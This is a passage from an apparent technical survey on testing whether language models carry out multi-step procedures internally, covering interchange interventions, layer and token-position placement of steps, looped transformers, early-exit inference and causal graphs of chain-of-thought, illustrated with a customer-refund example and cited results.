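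These methods compare two systems' sequences of states. A causal test must also change a state and check what follows, which is harder when steps vary in length. Suppose the source's check takes 12 tokens and the base's takes 30. The tester can copy the verdict from the last token of the source's check to the last token of the base's, but the base's earlier tokens may still carry the old verdict, and attention can pass it to later positions. The boundary rule therefore has to identify every position that holds the verdict, as well as where it first appears. Jumps need similar care because F has no row for a draft that stops mid-sentence.

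Steps of constant length avoid these problems, but if every draft took exactly 60 tokens, a site that tracked the token position would be hard to distinguish from one that tracked the current step. Grant and colleagues faced this problem in their counting task, where the count normally rises with the position. In some versions, they inserted tokens that the network had to ignore, so that the position advanced while the count stayed the same. A tester of the refund procedure could use requests that call for replies of very different lengths.

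## Steps placed at successive layers

A transformer can carry out a short procedure within the forward pass that produces a single token, without writing down any intermediate results. Only the order of the layers can then determine the order of the steps. For instance, when the refund model is about to write the first word of its reply, it might represent the result of the identity check at layer 12 and the choice between refusing and continuing at layer 20.

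A step that uses another step's result must come later in the forward pass, because each layer can affect only the layers above it. It is harder to tell whether the network has separate steps at all. It could instead go straight from the question to a memorised answer, or spread one gradual computation over many layers.

### Two-step tasks learned from examples

In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for successive steps in 15 two-step tasks. One task is to find the opposite of a word and capitalise it, so that "fast" becomes "Slow". Another is to pick the last of three countries and name its capital. Each prompt contained five solved examples and a new case, but no instructions or intermediate answers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

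Yang and colleagues tested where a model infers each rule by blocking its attention to the examples from a chosen layer upward. When the block started at the bottom layer, the model could not infer the task. When it started near the top, the model answered "Slow" as usual. For starting layers in between, the models often gave a partial answer such as "slow". As the starting layer moved up, accuracy on the partial answer fell and accuracy on the final answer rose, so the two curves crossed. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models infer the rule for the first step at lower layers than the rule for the second.

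Their next experiment tested whether the models represent each step in a form that works on its own. They averaged the activation at the last token over 100 two-step prompts, then inserted this average into prompts that called for only one of the steps and contained no examples. They measured the strength of the effect as

strength = (best accuracy with the insertion − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples)

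If a model scores 10% without examples, 90% with them and 70% with the insertion, the strength is 60/80 = 0.75. These are their results for six of the tasks in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Strength for the first step | Strength for the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Find the opposite, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Name the country's capital, then use lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Pick the last country, then name its capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
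| Pick the adjective, then find its opposite | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Pick the last item, then give its first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |
| Find the opposite, then translate into Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The mean of these twelve values is 0.66. Over all 15 tasks, the mean for the same model is about 0.60, and the means for the other three models are between 0.48 and 0.57. Finding opposites has a strength above 0.9 whether it comes first or second, so the kind of step seems to matter more than its position. Some steps barely transfer. When the task was to name a landmark's country and translate it into Spanish, the strengths in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.93 for naming the country and 0.01 for translating it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second step may be too entangled with the result of the first to work alone. The strengths also don't show the order of the steps, since each is taken from the layer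 that worked best for that step.

To see where the models apply the rules, the researchers used the logit lens, which translates the activation at each layer directly into predicted words. When the task was to name a capital in lower case, the ordinary spelling ("Paris") ranked highest in the middle layers, and the final answer ("paris") overtook it a few layers later. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the logit lens, like a probe, can recover information that the network doesn't use.

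They also tested written instructions instead of examples, using 69 prompts from TRACE, a benchmark that combines a task with several constraints. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the responses while they blocked its attention to the constraints from a given layer upward, and DeepSeek-V3, another language model, scored them from 0 to 10. Scores for output format rose sharply when the constraints stayed visible as far as layers 17 to 20, while scores for tone and required content rose gradually. The model evidently draws on different instructions at different depths, but these constraints, such as a polite tone and JSON format, all apply to the same text at once rather than as successive steps.

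None of these experiments changes an intermediate answer and checks whether the final answer follows. A plain interchange intervention wouldn't show whether a site holds the intermediate answer or the final one. Suppose the base word is "fast" and the source word is "hot". Moving the opposite, "cold", into the base run should produce "Cold", which is also what the source run produced, so a site that held the final answer would pass the same test. As with the arithmetic in the second section, the later step needs its own input. A tester could ask for a capital letter in the base run and a Spanish translation in the source run. The source run then produces "frío", and moving the English opposite into the base run should produce "Cold", which neither run produced on its own.

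The tasks are also simpler than most written procedures. Every case needs both steps, so nothing branches or stops early. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose steps of very different kinds and caution that their masking method may not separate similar ones. All four models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

### Is the price within the bounds?

An older experiment tested a written condition directly. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, told Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, to answer yes only if a price lay between two stated amounts and otherwise no. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four causal models of how it might decide:

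| Causal model | Variables aligned with the network | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | whether it is above the lower bound; whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | the midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | the two bounds as a pair | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

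All four causal models give the correct answer to every question, so only interventions can distinguish them. For example, suppose a base run has bounds of 2 and 6 dollars and a price of 7, and a source run has bounds of 1 and 4 dollars and a price of 0.50. Both answers are no, because the base price fails only the upper check and the source price fails only the lower one. If we move the result of the upper check from source to base, the base passes both checks and the prediction is yes. If we move the source's midpoint, 2.50, the prediction is no, because 7 is 4.50 away from it, which is more than half the width of the base's range, 2. If we move the source's bounds, the prediction is also no, because 7 is not between 1 and 4.

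Wu and colleagues searched seven layers, from 0 to 30 in steps of 5, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. Their training method, Boundless DAS, learns the size of each subspace as well as the rotation. A successful alignment needed only 5–10% of the activation's dimensions for each variable. For the causal model with both boundaries, they found the results of the checks at layer 10, a few tokens before the end of the prompt, where IIA was 0.83 with the trained rotation and 0.53 with a random one. IIA fell over the next few tokens and was high again at the last token, in higher layers. They infer that the network completes the checks at the earlier position and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer.

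Another of their tests bears on the order of checking and responding. They applied the alignment trained on "yes" and "no", without retraining, to a version of the task with the answers "True" and "False". The best IIA was 0.83. The pattern of IIA across sites was closer to the original when they left out the highest layers at the last token. This suggests that the network first represents the verdict in a form that doesn't depend on the answer's wording, then selects the word in layers near the top.

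The experiment does not show an order between the two checks, because the alignment places both at the same layer and token. It also cannot show whether Alpaca would skip the upper check after the lower one fails. A price below the lower bound is always below the upper bound too, so the skipped check could have had only one result. Distinguishing skipping from selecting requires two stopped runs whose remaining checks would have had different results.

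Training a rotation can produce misleading successes. When Wu and colleagues applied their method to the first layer of a network with random weights, it reached an IIA of up to 0.69, slightly more than the 0.66 from always predicting the most common label. The IIA of these alignments dropped to zero when anything about the task changed, whereas the IIA of those found in Alpaca stayed high. An alignment trained on the bounds 5.49 and 8.49 had a best IIA of 0.94, and it reached 0.95 on the bounds 2.51 and 5.51. With irrelevant text added before the instruction, the best IIA for both boundaries was 0.83.

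Alpaca is far weaker than current language models, and no one seems to have independently replicated the price task. The task appears as a worked example in Stanford NLP's software tutorial *Boundless DAS*, where the language model's accuracy before alignment is 0.92. Later researchers have applied the method to other behaviour, as in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026).

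### Results that arrive too late

A step can occur in the right order but at too late a layer to be useful. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions that require recalling two facts in succession, such as who is married to the performer of the song "Imagine". The model has to recall that John Lennon performed it and then that his wife was Yoko Ono. They excluded questions that the model could still answer when either the song or the word "performer" was removed, since it might be answering those with a shortcut.

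To find where each fact appears, they copied activations into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe them. They could often recover the performer's name from lower layers at the last token of the song's title. The final answer appeared in higher layers, at the last token of the question. For questions that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the intermediate name first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the final answer at layer 13.5, out of 32 layers.

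Biran and colleagues focused especially on questions where the model knew each fact separately but failed to combine them. For these questions, the averages for LLaMA 3 8B were 11.9 and 17.2. They propose that the model sometimes retrieves the first fact only after the layers that could have supplied the second. The intermediate name appeared later in failures for four of the six models, but slightly earlier for the other two.

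The researchers tested the explanation by copying an activation from a higher layer into a lower layer at the same token, so that the result would pass through the layers it had missed. In between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token, at least one choice of the two layers produced the correct answer. But a network with 32 layers has nearly 500 such choices, so some of these corrections may be luck. A stricter test would fix the two layers in advance.

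The refund procedure could fail in the same way. Suppose the network finishes comparing a customer's credentials at layer 25 but chooses between refusing and continuing at layers 15 to 20. A probe at layer 25 would find the correct result of the identity check, but changing that result would not affect the next token. The arrow from I to O would be missing from the network's computation for that token, even though the network had carried out the check.

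Evidence that models use additional layers for additional steps is mixed. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found no sign that Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models use more of their depth to combine intermediate results when a question involves more facts. Skipping layers in the upper half also affected the output much less than skipping those in the lower half. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) criticises the earlier measurements for averaging over all the tokens of long answers. It tests models on short stories about family relationships, in which the number of steps is easy to control and the answer is a single token. Its results partly differ from the earlier ones.

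Results are clearer for models trained on the task itself. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), models that had learned to answer chains of lookups found the intermediate entities layer by layer. The researchers checked this with probes and interventions, using pairs of inputs that differed in only one of the four entities along the chain. These results show that a network can place steps at successive layers, but not that a general-purpose model does so when it reads a new procedure.

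### How many steps fit into one pass

The number of layers limits how many successive steps a pass can contain, but a network can shorten some sequences of dependent steps. Suppose a procedure has eight transition rules, each of which returns the next control state given the current one. Applying them one at a time takes eight rounds. A network could instead combine neighbouring rules in pairs:

- After one round, four combined rules remain.
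- After two rounds, two remain.
- After three rounds, a single rule leads from the first control state directly to the last.

In general, combining n rules takes about log₂ n rounds. Each combined rule must list a result for every possible starting state, because the network hasn't yet computed which state will be current. With five control states, that is only five entries. But the retry loop's state includes the text of the draft, and no network could list a result for every possible draft, so it must write the first draft before it can revise it. A network that used the shortcut of combining rules would give the right answer without representing the intermediate control states of the run, so a tester would find no site for them.

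*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines a network's depth as the length of the longest path in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, provided that the circuit's size grows only polynomially with the number of the network's parameters. Without the size limit, a giant table of answers would count as a shallow circuit for even a complicated function. Finding the shallowest circuit is hard, but any circuit that meets these conditions gives an upper bound on the depth. The network's own layers form one such circuit, so counting them shows the most successive operations the network could need, though it may need fewer.

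According to *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026), a transformer whose depth stays fixed as inputs grow longer can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. Composing a long series of rearrangements of five objects is a standard example of a problem thought to lie outside this class, but proving this would require settling an open question about circuits. The claim that function composition in general needs depth proportional to the number of functions is also a conjecture.

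*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) examines a middle case, transformers whose depth grows logarithmically with input length. The pairwise shortcut needs depth of this kind.

These theorems matter for retry loops with no limit, but not for the three drafts of the refund procedure. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of the formal results, calls relating them to trained models a central remaining challenge. A network with enough layers for a procedure may not have learned to use them for it.

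### Looped transformers

A looped transformer gains depth without adding weights by passing its activations through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Four layers used eight times, for example, give 32 layers of computation. Each pass produces new activations, so the causal graph stays acyclic for any finite number of loops. Because every loop applies the same function, such a network seems well suited to a sequential model with one loop for each step of the procedure.

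*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares the activations of four looped models after each loop with those after 128 loops, using 256 mathematical word problems. The activations settled quickly in three models (Huginn-0125, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use loops) but kept drifting in the fourth, Ouro. In the models that settled, different layers in the block still held different activations, but each layer returned to its own values on every loop. Their attention patterns also became stable.

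Part of the reason is input injection, which means feeding the original input back into the block at the start of every loop. If we ignore the nonlinear part of the computation, the state x changes according to

x_(t+1) = A·x_t + B·e

where e is the encoded input and A and B are matrices. This has the same form as the process for which Rubenstein and colleagues proved that a cyclic model can be exact. It settles on a single limit if all the eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Blayney and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue in three converted models, including the Llama model, and found values from 0.45 to 0.52. Without input injection, A is the identity matrix in this approximation, so nothing pulls the state towards a limit. The approximation doesn't apply to Ouro or Huginn-0125, which rescale their activations in a way that the equation leaves out.

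A cyclic equation could therefore describe the final state of some looped networks better than it describes the retry loop. However, a network that settles has trouble keeping count. A procedure with at most three drafts needs the attempt number to change with each attempt, and a number held in the activations cannot change once they repeat. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a design that deliberately discourages counting. It starts from random noise and injects the input on every loop, to push the network towards a state that depends on the input instead of the number of loops.

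Individual loops don't line up neatly with steps either. According to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), tokens in Huginn settle after different numbers of loops, and a later token may settle before an earlier one. The correlation between a token's position and the number of loops it needs is only 0.14. A tester who assigned "verify" to the third loop would examine some tokens before they had settled and others long after. Blayney and colleagues also found that each loop tends to repeat the stages that an ordinary transformer goes through once, so a loop resembles another full pass more than the next step of a procedure. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence for a step-by-step chain of thought inside the loops as mixed.

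A network's activations can settle before it has finished the task. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026), a model trained with a fixed number of loops settled into a stable direction of activation when it ran for longer, but its prediction error rose from 2.92 to 4.06 over the extra loops. The activations approached a state from which the network had never learned to predict. A network could also set its halt flag to 1 while other activations are still changing. Watching for activations that stop changing is therefore not enough to identify the flag, and a tester would have to reset it to 0 and see whether the procedure resumes.

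### Early exit and early-exit inference

In research on language models, "early exit" also refers to an inference method in which a network produces a token from one of its middle layers and skips the remaining layers to save computation. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) traces this method to Elbayad and colleagues in 2020, and the use of confidence thresholds for language models to Schuster and colleagues in 2022.

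*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) describes a simple early-exit rule for questions with a fixed set of answers. After each layer, the system converts the activation into probabilities for the possible answers and treats the highest probability as its confidence. It returns the most probable answer at the first layer where confidence exceeds a threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.9, the system would continue past layer 10 if its confidence there was 0.55, and would answer at layer 14 if confidence first exceeded 0.9 there.

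| | Early exit in a procedure | Early-exit inference |
|---|---|---|
| What ends | the remaining steps | the remaining layers for one token |
| What triggers it | the result of a check | confidence in the next token or answer |
| What happens at the next token | the procedure is still over | computation starts again at the bottom layer |

Ending a procedure early and skipping layers can occur separately. An ordinary transformer that refuses a customer still runs all its layers for every word of the refusal. The decision to refuse also has to persist through those layers, each of which adds something to the residual stream. If the network sets a halt flag at layer 12, a tester should be able to follow its effect through the layers above. Conversely, a system with early-exit inference might skip the upper layers for an easy word in the middle of a second draft, even though the procedure is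 far from finished.

*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports that producing every token from a middle layer and skipping the later layers failed, even for text on which that layer had seemed adequate, because each poor token became part of the input for the next and the errors built up. Running the full network at every second or fourth token didn't fix this. With half the usual computation, the fixed schedule gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 14.4, while a system that used the full network whenever its confidence was low reached 3.2 with the same amount of computation.

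Early-exit inference also limits where a tester can intervene. If the system produces a token at layer 14, the activations above that layer don't exist for that token unless the system computes them later, so an interchange intervention at layer 20 has nothing to replace. A check that the network performs only at layer 20 can't influence the token either. The system might then begin a reply with high confidence before running the layers that would have detected the customer's invalid credentials.

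## Steps and state placed at token positions

A causal model can assign successive steps to successive token positions as well as to successive layers. One step might finish at the customer's account number, another at the purchase date, and a third just before the reply. Within a forward pass, only attention carries a result from one position to another.

### Storing a result and fetching it later

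At each layer, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. It compares the query at position i with the keys at positions 1 to i, and passes on a weighted sum of the values:

output(i) = Σ w(i, j) · value(j), where w(i, j) is proportional to exp(query(i) · key(j))

With only two positions, scores of 4 and 0 give weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the head passes on the first position's value almost unchanged.

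Suppose the network finishes the identity check at the last token of the account number and stores the result, I, there. Just before the network writes the reply, a query at the current position can match the key stored with I and fetch the result. If this happens at layer 20, a tester has to swap I at that last token below layer 20, because a swap higher up would not change what was fetched.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this kind of retrieval in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. They propose that the network answers in two lookups, which they call lookbacks:

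1. The network marks each character, container and drink as first or second. At the token "coffee", it stores the marks of Carla and the cup (the address) beside the drink's own mark, "second" (the payload). The question brings another copy of Carla's and the cup's marks to the last token (the pointer). Attention matches pointer with address and fetches "second".
2. The mark "second" now acts as a pointer itself, and attention uses it to fetch the word "coffee".

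To test this, they used a source story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activation at the last token from the source run into the base run, one layer at a time, for 80 pairs of stories. After layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the activation held the finished answer. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed to "beer", which neither run had given. The hypothesis predicts this, because the copied mark "first" leads to beer in the base story.

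A site can therefore hold a pointer to a result instead of the result itself, and the two cases lead to different predictions. Suppose that in a base run of the refund procedure the first draft fails and the second passes, while in the source run the first draft passes. A tester copies the activation at the point of decision from the source run to the base run. If the activation holds the verdict, nothing changes, because the current verdict is 1 in both runs. If it holds a pointer to the first verdict, the model retrieves the base run's first verdict, which is 0, and writes another draft.

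Pointers can also cause a tester who examines one position at a time to miss a variable. In some of the stories, a sentence states whether one character can see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues swapped activations between runs with different versions of this sentence. Swapping at the sentence changed the answer only between layers 10 and 23, and swapping at the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither swap changed the answer alone, but doing both together did. Prakash and colleagues explain that changing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched, so the lookup fails.

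### The same variable at different positions

These experiments compare stories with the same layout, but real requests vary in length. Suppose a shop receives two on 7 October, and each word or number is one token:

- "Account 4471, bought 2 October, kettle leaks"
- "Hello, my account is 9012 and I bought this lamp on 3 August but it flickers"

Both customers have valid credentials. The first customer's purchase is recent, so the model drafts a reply and checks it in writing. The second customer's purchase is 65 days old, so the model escalates the case and stops.

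| Variable | Possible location | Position in first run | Position in second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | last token of the account number | 2 | 5 |
| G | last token of the purchase date | 5 | 13 |
| V1 | last token of the first check | 60 | none |

Position 5 is the end of the date in the first request and the account number in the second. Swapping the activations there would replace the result of the identity check in the second run with the result of the age check from the first.

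V1 poses a further problem because the second run never checked a draft, so it has no position where a verdict could be read. A step skipped within a forward pass still leaves an activation that an alignment can translate into ⊥. Here the alignment has to treat the missing position itself as ⊥, and the tester can neither copy a verdict from the second run nor insert one into it. Position 60 might contain a word of the escalation message, or the run might have ended before it. To compare runs that stopped with runs that didn't, the tester must either use a position that both have, such as the last token before the reply, or release the exit and let the model write the missing draft.

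The simplest way to choose a token position is to use a fixed one, which works when every prompt follows one template. Counting from the end of the prompt allows for some variation in length. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), which studies how concepts form across layers, reads the last token by default and warns that its results may not generalise to concepts represented elsewhere. It cites evidence that models represent harmfulness at the last token of an instruction but refusal at the last token of the text that follows the instruction. A tester who read only one of these positions could miss the concept represented at the other.

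Researchers can also define a position by its role, such as "last token of the date". *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a schema that divides each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. This solves the problem with position 5, but the labels reflect how a person divides the text. If the network finishes the age check one token after the date, a tester who reads only the date's last token will miss the result.

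The third option is to train a second network to find the positions. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for Llama3-8B, using a network that selects both the token positions and the subspace for a given concept. It is designed to reduce the risk that such a powerful method adds information to the model instead of finding what is there. For example, a selector that reads the whole request could itself compute whether the credentials match, then choose one position for valid customers and another for invalid ones. The choice of position would then encode the result of the check, even if the tested network had never computed it. Rules based on roles are less flexible, but they avoid this risk as long as the roles don't depend on the result.

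### Running state and its shortcuts

Some procedures need a state that changes as the model reads. Suppose the prompt contains a log of a refund case: identity confirmed, purchase recent, draft written, draft failed, draft written. To continue, the model has to infer that the current step is "verify". A sequential model would update its control state after every entry.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such updates into four levels of difficulty. Each has a counterpart in written procedures:

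| Update | Example |
|---|---|
| write a value once | set the halt flag |
| overwrite it with a new value | record the latest verdict |
| compute it from its old value | switch between two reviewers who take turns |
| swap it with another variable | let two reviewers exchange cases |

The attempt number in the refund procedure is as easy as the first level because it stops at three and never returns to an earlier value, although adding 1 for each draft may make it look like the third level. Taking turns is harder because the state keeps returning to earlier values.

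The researchers trained transformers with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates. The transformers learned the first two levels at these lengths but lost accuracy on longer sequences, and they didn't fully learn the fourth level even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture that carries a state from each token to the next, remained accurate on the first three levels for up to 64,000 updates. Recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, did well on the first two levels, but their accuracy on the other two fell to chance as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

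Transformers have difficulty with long sequences partly because each step-by-step update needs another layer. A 16-layer network can follow only about 16 updates this way in a single forward pass.

A transformer can track more steps than it has layers if it doesn't compute them one at a time. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to track the states of 19 automata, which are machines with a finite set of states and a fixed transition rule, over sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The networks had too few layers for 100 successive updates, so they must have used a parallel shortcut.

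Liu and colleagues prove that the shortcut from the previous section, combining neighbouring transitions in pairs, works for every finite automaton. Many automata need only a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. For example, when two reviewers alternate, a network can find whose turn it is by counting all the handovers at once and checking whether the total is odd.

This shortcut relies on a total that a step-by-step model doesn't contain, and the total can cause its own errors. If half the inputs in training are handovers, most sequences of 100 contain around 50, so the network may never learn whether a total of 90 is odd or even. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell for unusual totals and for longer sequences. Training the network to write out intermediate states restored the step-by-step solution, which generalised much better.

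### Evidence from permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested how networks compute a running state. They fine-tuned language models, mainly Pythia-160M, to track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements and give their order after each one.

For each test, they changed the first rearrangement, which changed the final order. Then they restored the original activations from the first position up to some position t, at one layer only, and measured how far the model returned to its original answer:

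recovery = (score after restoring − score with the change) / (original score − score with the change)

The score is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the new one. If the score is 4 originally, −4 with the change and 2 after restoring, the recovery is 6/8 = 0.75.

Different algorithms predict different results. For eight rearrangements, this table shows the last position that the tester must restore to recover the original answer:

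| Layer | Step by step | Combining in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 |

Under the step-by-step algorithm, information about the first rearrangement moves one position further at each layer. When the network combines rearrangements in pairs, the distance this information has moved doubles at each layer.

Li and colleagues found the doubling pattern in some networks. Other networks first worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders, and then found the rest by a similar pairwise method. Training runs that differed only in the order of the training data could produce different algorithms. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step updating, which is unsurprising for long sequences because Pythia-160M has only 12 layers. They caution that a matching pattern is necessary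 but not sufficient to establish an algorithm, and that models may track situations in ordinary language differently.

The pairwise algorithm conflicts with a sequential high-level model even when it computes every state correctly. Let s_t be the order after rearrangement t. In the idealised algorithm, position 8 computes s_8 by combining s_4 with the joint effect of rearrangements 5 to 8. Position 7 computes s_7, but the network doesn't use it to compute s_8. A probe would recover all eight states in sequence, which could suggest that each is computed from the one before. But swapping s_7 for a different order would leave the network's s_8 unchanged, whereas the sequential model predicts that s_8 would change.

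The high-level model for such a network should be a tree of combined transitions. This model is acyclic and gives the same outputs as the sequential model, but s_8 has arrows from s_4 and from the combined effect of the later rearrangements, not from s_7. A single transition rule still describes how the states are related, but not how the network computes them. The two algorithms are hard to tell apart on a refund log with only two or three entries, because their patterns of recovery differ only from layer 2 onwards.

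### State that the network can recover but may not use

Earlier research on program states relied on probes. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) studied a 350-million-parameter network that had learned to write programs for a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. Its training data included the grid before and after each program and the program's 6 to 10 actions, but not the states in between. They wrote an acyclic causal model of the data, in which each action and the state before it determine the next state. They then trained probes to recover the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock.

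A probe might learn to simulate the robot by itself, so Jin and Rinard also trained probes on states from a world where the actions had different meanings, such as "turn right" making the robot turn left. If the probes did better on the true states, the difference had to come from the network. For states after 6 to 10 actions, a probe with one hidden layer was about 48% accurate, 12 percentage points higher than in the altered world. For shorter and longer programs, it was about 52% accurate, but the advantage was only 4 points. The network had therefore learned something about intermediate states. But they did not intervene on its activations, so their results don't show whether the network used those states to write programs.

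Two studies from 2026 add interventions, both on bracket languages. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on strings that interleave several types of bracket. At each position, the network had to list every bracket that could come next. A closing bracket is allowed only if a bracket of the same type is still open, so the network has to keep a count of open brackets for each type.

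Singh trained a probe to recover one of these counts from the network's hidden state h, took the probe's main direction w, and removed it:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

The share of strings with no errors fell to nearly 0, while removing random directions had no effect. This measure magnifies small errors. A network that is right at 95% of positions, with independent errors, gets only about 8% of 50-token strings entirely right. More importantly, Singh passed the altered states only through the output head, the final layer that turns them into predictions, without rerunning the transformer. The result therefore shows that the output head uses the count, but not that the network uses one count to compute the next, as in the sequential model.

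Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) reached a different result on a related task in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. Their brackets had to close in the reverse of the order in which they opened, just as a procedure that calls another must wait for it to finish before continuing. To choose the right closing bracket, the network needs the type of the most recent bracket still open. In small transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer, probes also recovered the number of open brackets (depth) and how far apart two brackets are in the nested structure (distance).

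Removing the depth direction caused no loss of accuracy in their harder tests. For distance, they removed subspaces of different sizes from a 64-dimensional hidden state and compared the loss with that from random subspaces:

| Dimensions removed | Accuracy lost, distance subspace | Accuracy lost, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

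By contrast, blocking attention from the closing position to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on brackets at least 10 positions apart, while blocking a random connection lowered it by only 0.014. The network evidently retrieves the bracket's type at the closing position, much as Llama retrieved the drink.

Depth and distance may still affect where the network attends. When Sharma and colleagues removed eight dimensions associated with the probes from the queries and keys instead of the hidden state, the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78. The probes read the output of the last layer. If the hidden-state ablations were also made there, they came after attention to the bracket had been computed, and a variable removed that late can appear unused even if attention depended on it.

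Blocking attention can also fail to detect a variable that the network passes along more than one route. In a related experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained four networks to match a verb to its subject. Blocking attention from verb to subject in the second layer reduced three of them to chance. The fourth failed only when they blocked it in both layers. If blocking one connection between a stored verdict and the reply changes nothing, a tester should look for a second before concluding that the reply does not depend on the verdict.

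## Steps written out in a chain of thought

A chain of thought is reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Each written step becomes input to every later forward pass, which lets a transformer run a loop. The number of steps can therefore depend on the case and exceed what the layers of one pass allow.

In the refund procedure, a model might write one draft and one check before the reply if the first draft passes, and three of each if the first two drafts fail. Anyone can read or change these checks, but their presence doesn't show that the outcome depends on them.

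### A causal graph of written reasoning

Suppose the model writes two sentences about the customer's identity before it acts, one with the verdict and one with the next step.

| Variable | Content | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|
| X | the instructions and the customer's case | none |
| C1 | the written verdict, "pass" or "fail" | X |
| C2 | the written next step, "continue" or "refuse" | X, C1 |
| Y | what the model does, continue or refuse | X, C1, C2 |

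The graph needs an arrow from X to Y in addition to the route through the written steps, X → C1 → C2 → Y, because attention gives the reply access to the whole text. This arrow represents the network comparing the credentials a second time, or using a result it computed before it wrote anything. In either case, the written steps may have no influence on the reply. The arrows X → C2 and C1 → Y each bypass one step.

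The order of the output can also remove arrows from the causal model. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), on models that act on what they see, contrasts "think-then-act" with "decide-then-explain". In "decide-then-explain", the model outputs its decision first, so the explanation that follows cannot affect it.

The graph of the written steps in a single run has no cycles, like the graph of the network's activations. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) draws arrows to each written step from a smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to derive it, so every arrow points to a later step. Steps that a run never writes take the value ⊥.

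Written steps are good candidates for the procedure's variables. Their values are readable, so a tester doesn't need to train a rotation to find them. The text also shows where each step begins and ends, which makes steps of varying length much easier to handle. Replacing a written step with fixed words is a hard intervention. If a procedure is too long for one forward pass, some of its intermediate results have to pass through the text, because sampled tokens are the only route back to the lower layers.

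An alignment still needs a map from text to values, since "the details match" and "identity confirmed" both mean C1 = "pass". It must also account for the arrows that bypass the text.

### Direct and indirect effects of a changed verdict

Consider a customer with valid credentials, for whom the model always writes "pass" and "continue" and never refuses. A tester changes the written verdict from "pass" to "fail" and lets the model write the rest. In this invented example, two things can happen:

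- In 60% of runs, the model writes "refuse" as the next step, and it always refuses.
- In the other 40%, the model writes "continue" because the credentials match after all. It still refuses in 20% of these runs.

The total effect of the edit on the refusal rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

To measure the direct effect, the tester changes the verdict but keeps the original next step, "continue". If the model then refuses in 20% of runs, the direct effect is 0.20, and the remaining 0.48 goes through C2. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) applies these definitions to an agent's steps. It holds every later step at the action the agent originally took, then subtracts the resulting direct effect from the total to get the mediated effect.

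Neither number measures the bypass from X to Y, because the credentials stayed the same. For that, the tester has to change the credentials and the written steps separately. Suppose these are the refusal rates:

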